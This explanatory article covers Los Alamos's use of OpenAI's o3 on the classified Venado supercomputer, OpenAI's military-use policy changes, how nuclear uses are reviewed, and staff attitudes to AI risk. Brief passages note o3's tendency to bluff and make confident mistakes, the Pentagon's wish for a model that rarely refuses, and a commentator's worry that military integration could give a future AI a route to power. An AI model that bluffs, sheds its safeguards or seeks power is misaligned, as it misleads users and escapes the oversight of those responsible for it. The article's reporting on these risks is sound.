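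Vox reported in April 2026 that Mission and Vision would both debut that summer, but only a first test server was due by then. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Codesign results in powerful technology for Mission and Vision supercomputers* (2026), a small system called Starlight, the first part of Mission, was to follow later in 2026. The lab and NNSA (2026) expect to deploy both machines fully in 2027 and 2028, while the original plan was to have both operating in 2027. A third system, Veritas, will serve the research that the lab funds from its own budget.

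Each graphics processor in the new machines is designed to deliver more than 12 times the AI performance of one in Venado, but the "10 exaflops" episode is a reason to ask which kind of arithmetic that target refers to. In the lab's early tests, NVIDIA reports, the new general-purpose processor was seven times as fast on URSA's work as the processors in Crossroads. The announcements don't specify whether OpenAI's models will run on either machine.

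### Other companies and the Genesis Mission

NVIDIA, the lab's other main AI partner, has worked with Los Alamos for longer than OpenAI has. They have collaborated on processors for more than a decade. The lab tests early designs on its own programs and asks for features such as faster access to memory. This gives Los Alamos chips that suit its simulations, and requests from such a demanding customer can improve NVIDIA's products for everyone else.

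Meta has worked with the lab on a smaller scale. According to the lab, Meta led a project that used Los Alamos software to create a large set of molecular simulations for training AI models. Anthropic, Google and xAI do not appear in the lab's announcements about Venado or its successors.

OpenAI's newest commitments to government science come through the Genesis Mission, a DOE programme that President Trump launched in November 2025. It aims to double the productivity of American research within a decade by combining AI with the national laboratories' data, supercomputers and experiments. Los Alamos has won funding for seven projects in areas including fusion, nuclear energy and national security. *Los Alamos, Sandia to work on AI projects for Trump’s Genesis Mission* (Horwath, 2026) reports that the two laboratories will lead 13 projects between them.

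On 22 July 2026 OpenAI promised Genesis researchers across the country:

- $4 million of access to Codex, its coding tool, for about 2,000 people, or roughly $2,000 each
- $3 million of free use of its models for two large research campaigns, one of them a search for better superconductors
- up to $10 million of model use for $2.5 million, a discount of 75%
- access for selected laboratory staff to GPT-Rosalind, a biology model, and to advanced cybersecurity tools

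OpenAI did not set aside a share of the new commitments for Los Alamos, but it cited Venado and the biology study as earlier work they would build on. Codex and the models available through paid access normally run on outside servers, so most of the offer probably concerns unclassified research and would not change what weapons scientists can use on Venado.

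## What are the objections to using a commercial model in nuclear weapons research?

Critics object that weapons work doesn't fit OpenAI's mission, and that language models make confident mistakes. Secrecy also keeps outsiders from judging the results, and the move to a classified network took the Venado supercomputer away from civilian scientists. Most critics were discussing OpenAI's military work in general or the government's wider use of AI rather than Venado itself, and some of their arguments apply to Los Alamos better than others. The most serious gap is in OpenAI's public account of how it reviews nuclear uses of its model.

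### Weapons work and OpenAI's mission

OpenAI says its mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Until 10 January 2024, its usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare". The company then rewrote the policy, keeping a rule against developing or using weapons but dropping the words "military and warfare", as The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024) reported. Niko Felix, a spokesperson, said OpenAI wanted principles that were easy to remember and apply. Felix later said the company also wanted to pursue some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools with the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA.

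Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written with OpenAI researchers about military risks, told The Intercept that OpenAI's new policy stressed legality over safety. Much weapons work is legal, so a rule based on legality would permit much of it. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology at Lancaster University, thought the change allowed OpenAI to support military infrastructure while claiming not to work on weapons. She called that position "disingenuous" because a weapon depends on the systems around it. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, found the remaining language vague and questioned how OpenAI would enforce it.

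They were speaking a year before the Venado agreement, which goes further than the cases they had in mind. Los Alamos designs nuclear weapons and makes some of their parts. When Mike Lang of the lab's AI office talks about new explosives and cheaper components, he is describing weapons development in the ordinary sense. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, still prohibits weapons development, including nuclear weapons. But OpenAI can grant a partner an exception for a particular use, so the work at Los Alamos doesn't necessarily break the rules. The policy doesn't name any partner that has an exception. It also applies to "services", and it's unclear whether that includes a model running on a government computer.

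OpenAI answered in its January 2025 announcement that the laboratories' nuclear security programme focuses on "reducing the risk of nuclear war" and on securing nuclear materials. It said that supporting this work was critical as part of its commitment to national security. Bob Webster, then the lab's deputy director for weapons, defended the arsenal more bluntly, telling Vox, "We build them not to do something stupid."

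People have long disagreed about whether a reliable arsenal deters war. Those who think it does have reason to welcome a tool that helps keep old weapons dependable without test explosions, and an explosive that doesn't detonate when dropped would be safer either way. But OpenAI's wording fits securing nuclear materials much better than it fits making warhead parts more cheaply. Gizmodo's headline, *OpenAI Is Getting Into the Nuclear Weapons Game*, was blunter and closer to what Lang later described.

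### Who reviews the nuclear uses?

OpenAI promised "careful and selective review of use cases" and AI safety consultations from its researchers with security clearances. This could mean that those researchers review the uses, or that they only give advice while someone else decides. "Selective" could mean that OpenAI approves only some uses or that it examines only some. The announcement doesn't say who can refuse a project, and Vox's account of the installation, the fullest independent one, doesn't mention the review.

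In a later, undated statement of its principles for national security partnerships, OpenAI says it plans to apply a set process to each opportunity and build up precedents from its decisions. It will share these within the company, as far as secrecy allows, but doesn't promise to publish them. It rules out mass domestic surveillance, uses of force without proper human judgement, and attempts to evade the law or oversight. The statement doesn't rule out offensive military operations or mention nuclear weapons.

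OpenAI also concedes in its principles that its view of what happens in highly sensitive settings "may appropriately be limited". For high-risk uses, the company wants government officials to be able to oversee the system, with audit logs or automatic misuse detectors where the risk warrants them. Both could work on a closed network, because cleared officials could read the records on site. The statement doesn't specify whether Venado has either.

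OpenAI described much tighter control when it agreed in February 2026 to supply models for the Pentagon's classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) says the company will provide the models only through the cloud. It will run and update the safety software itself, with cleared staff involved, so that it can "independently verify" that the Pentagon respects the limits. At Los Alamos, the weights sit on the lab's own machine, so OpenAI could check how they are used there only if its staff had access to the site or the lab gave them records.

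OpenAI also claimed that the Pentagon deal had more guardrails than any earlier agreement for classified AI, which, taken literally, includes its own agreement with Los Alamos. It said it had at first held back from classified contracts because its safeguards weren't ready, but by then o3 had been running on a classified network at Los Alamos for six months. OpenAI may have meant only contracts with the Pentagon. There is also a good reason for some of the difference between the agreements, since the cloud-only rule is partly meant to keep models off devices that could become autonomous weapons, and Venado is not such a device. But the post doesn't mention Los Alamos or give this explanation.

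Government customers may want fewer safeguards. Biddle (2026) drew on a public records lawsuit to report, in *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, that the Pentagon sought a tool with "minimal refusal rates" from OpenAI. A weapons laboratory has an obvious reason to want the same thing, because its designers would have little use for a chatbot that won't discuss explosives. OpenAI said in February that it was unwilling to remove key safeguards to improve performance on national security work. It did not explain in its announcement of the Los Alamos deal which questions the model on Venado would refuse.

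### Confident mistakes

An editor at the technology site Futurism responded to the 2025 deal by warning against giving "any amount of control over nuclear weapons to a busted AI system", but this misdescribes the deal. Scientists at three laboratories type questions to o3 and read its answers, and nobody has proposed connecting it to a weapon.

In Scientific American's *Trump’s Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons*, Herbert Lin, a security scholar at Stanford, places uses of AI on a scale of risk. The scale runs from a grammar checker for a policy memo to an AI system that decides to launch a nuclear attack, which Lin says nobody in the military or the National Security Council wants. The article places the Genesis Mission's weapons projects in between. Seven of the programme's 26 challenges concern nuclear weapons and national security. One would search old test records, some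 handwritten or on film, and another would speed up the handoff from weapons designers to producers. The known uses of Venado seem to fall in the same middle range.

Mistakes there could still matter. A chatbot that could send beginners looking for a red button that didn't exist could also misread an old test report and sound just as confident. Lin warns that many people treat AI as "an oracle that can tell you truth", which it isn't. Khlaaf made a similar point in 2024, saying that language models are inaccurate and invent things, although her concern was civilian casualties in war. AI Now Institute's *Fission for Algorithms* (2025) also warns about generative AI in nuclear work, but it covers nuclear facility licensing and safeguards against proliferation, not weapons research.

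How easily staff could catch such a mistake depends on the task. They can run simulation code and compare its output with data from real tests. They would have to make and test a new explosive before anyone put it in a weapon. A summary of thousands of pages of records is harder to check, because staff would have to read the pages the model was supposed to save them from reading. Vox's article doesn't describe how the lab checks o3's answers, though scientists there presumably still review one another's work as usual.

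That review depends on people having the time and skill to do it. OpenAI warns in its principles that human reviewers may defer to an AI system or be unable to keep up with it. Gary Grider, the lab's head of high-performance computing, told Vox, "I hope to hell we can get out of the code business." Earl Lawrence, chief scientist of the AI office, was more cautious and said the lab had to be "intentional" about training new scientists. Junior researchers have traditionally learned by doing the routine work that AI is taking over. If they stop doing it, the lab may have fewer people who can recognise a plausible but wrong answer.

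### Evaluator and customer

Los Alamos both tests OpenAI's models and relies on them. It presented itself as an evaluator in 2024, when it announced the biology study and the group it had set up to assess AI risks. In April 2025, the lab's *Laboratory researchers converge to test and train scientific AI models* described an event where nearly 250 people from Los Alamos and Sandia gathered data on how AI models performed. A few months later, weapons scientists were using o3 on Venado.

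Los Alamos could judge a commercial model more leniently because a laboratory that can't build a comparable model has reason to stay on good terms with a company that can. Aric Hagberg, who leads the lab's computational sciences division, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here."

There is little evidence that a conflict of interest has biased the lab's evaluations. Los Alamos paid for the biology study from its own research funds, and the paper reported the model's faults in detail. The lab's public summary did overstate the results, but it made ChatGPT seem both more useful and more dangerous, which did not clearly favour OpenAI. Regular use also helps evaluators learn where a model fails. The conflict would matter more in a classified evaluation, because outside researchers couldn't repeat the test or read the data. Cleared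 inspectors or congressional staff with no part in the arrangement would be better placed to check such an evaluation.

Bahrad Sokhansanj, a researcher at the Institute for Law and AI who used to work at Livermore, worries that Genesis could speed up dangerous discoveries as well as useful ones. He told Scientific American that DOE should spend some of the programme's resources on countermeasures and on cybersecurity, so that hackers can't steal the results. His argument supports keeping weapons data secret, but it is a weaker reason for withholding how many uses OpenAI has reviewed or turned down, since that count would reveal little about a weapon.

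Outsiders therefore depend heavily on one visit by a reporter, Joshua Keating. The lab chose what he could see and wouldn't let him question the model. The Outrider Foundation, which funds journalism on nuclear issues, supported his article. Keating disclosed that Vox Media has a partnership agreement with OpenAI and said the reporting was editorially independent.

### Lost projects, power and water

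The move to the classified network cut off several scientific projects under way on Venado, according to Vox. The article doesn't list the projects or report what happened to them. Venado had made possible research such as Danny Perez's atomic simulations.

Mark Chadwick of Los Alamos National Laboratory said in May 2025 that the plan had always been to move Venado to the secure network. The lab can therefore fairly reply that civilian use was always meant to be temporary. But that makes OpenAI's announcement of the deal look worse, because OpenAI described Venado as a machine designed for breakthroughs in materials science, renewable energy and astrophysics without mentioning that it would soon move to a network most civilian scientists can't use.

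The lab's remedy is its planned Vision computer, but researchers who lost access to Venado in 2025 could wait two or three years for it. Some may have since moved to other machines, which would reduce the loss.

Federal officials recently adopted a plan to expand Los Alamos that includes another supercomputing complex. Critics outside the lab, whom Vox doesn't name, say the plan fails to account for the electricity and water the site will use, or for the hazardous waste from making plutonium pits, the cores of nuclear weapons. Grider said he had never expected to spend so much time thinking about power and water. The lab also now replaces its machines after roughly three to five years, instead of five or six.

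*Why we need supercomputers — and electricity* (Mason, 2024), by the lab's director, had already linked the two needs on the day Venado opened. Several scientists told Keating that AI could eventually help produce more energy than it uses, for example by finding heat-resistant materials for fusion reactors. That benefit would be large but distant, and it doesn't address a complaint about water use in New Mexico now. The complaint is also only loosely connected to OpenAI, because Venado was running before o3 arrived and the lab would want new supercomputers for its simulations even without a chatbot.

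### What do the lab's staff think about AI risk?

Keating found researchers "remarkably sanguine" about the possibility of AI causing a global catastrophe. Webster said that people imagine the lab is building Skynet, the murderous AI of the *Terminator* films, and that this is "not what's going on here at all". Alex Scheinker, a physicist who uses AI to run the lab's particle accelerator, called it "just more math". Geoff Fairchild, deputy director of the National Security AI Office, said he had no "p(doom)", Silicon Valley slang for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to global catastrophe. He doubted that most of his colleagues had one either, telling Vox, "We don't talk about it."

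Any number for the risk would be largely a guess, so it is reasonable not to have one. It is more surprising that a leader of the office responsible for AI at a weapons laboratory had never discussed the risk. Still, Keating spoke to a handful of people at a site with about 18,000 employees, and others there do take some dangers seriously. Lawrence said in a profile published by the lab that the technology has "scary parts" which people there "understand better than most". The biology study examined one of those dangers, the deliberate misuse of AI by people. Staff can work hard on that problem and still give little thought to whether an AI system might itself act against its users.

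Some of the people Keating met compared today's AI "doomers" to the wartime scientists who feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, apparently as reassurance. Manhattan Project physicists took that fear seriously enough to calculate whether it could happen, and concluded that it couldn't, but nobody has a comparable calculation for advanced AI.

Lang thought it was a mistake to describe AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race with China. But DOE, the lab's parent department, declared on social media that "AI is the next Manhattan Project" and that the United States would win, according to *All Watched Over By Machines of Loving Grace*, an Angry Planet essay on nuclear weapons and AI.

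Some AI safety commentators who discussed Keating's article online thought the staff's lack of concern was worth knowing about but doubted that o3 was capable enough to cause a catastrophe. One was more worried by o3's tendency to bluff, and hoped the lab used it only for work that people could verify. Another suggested that building special versions of commercial models into the military could give a future AI system an easy route to power. That concern will become harder to dismiss if the lab replaces o3 with stronger models.
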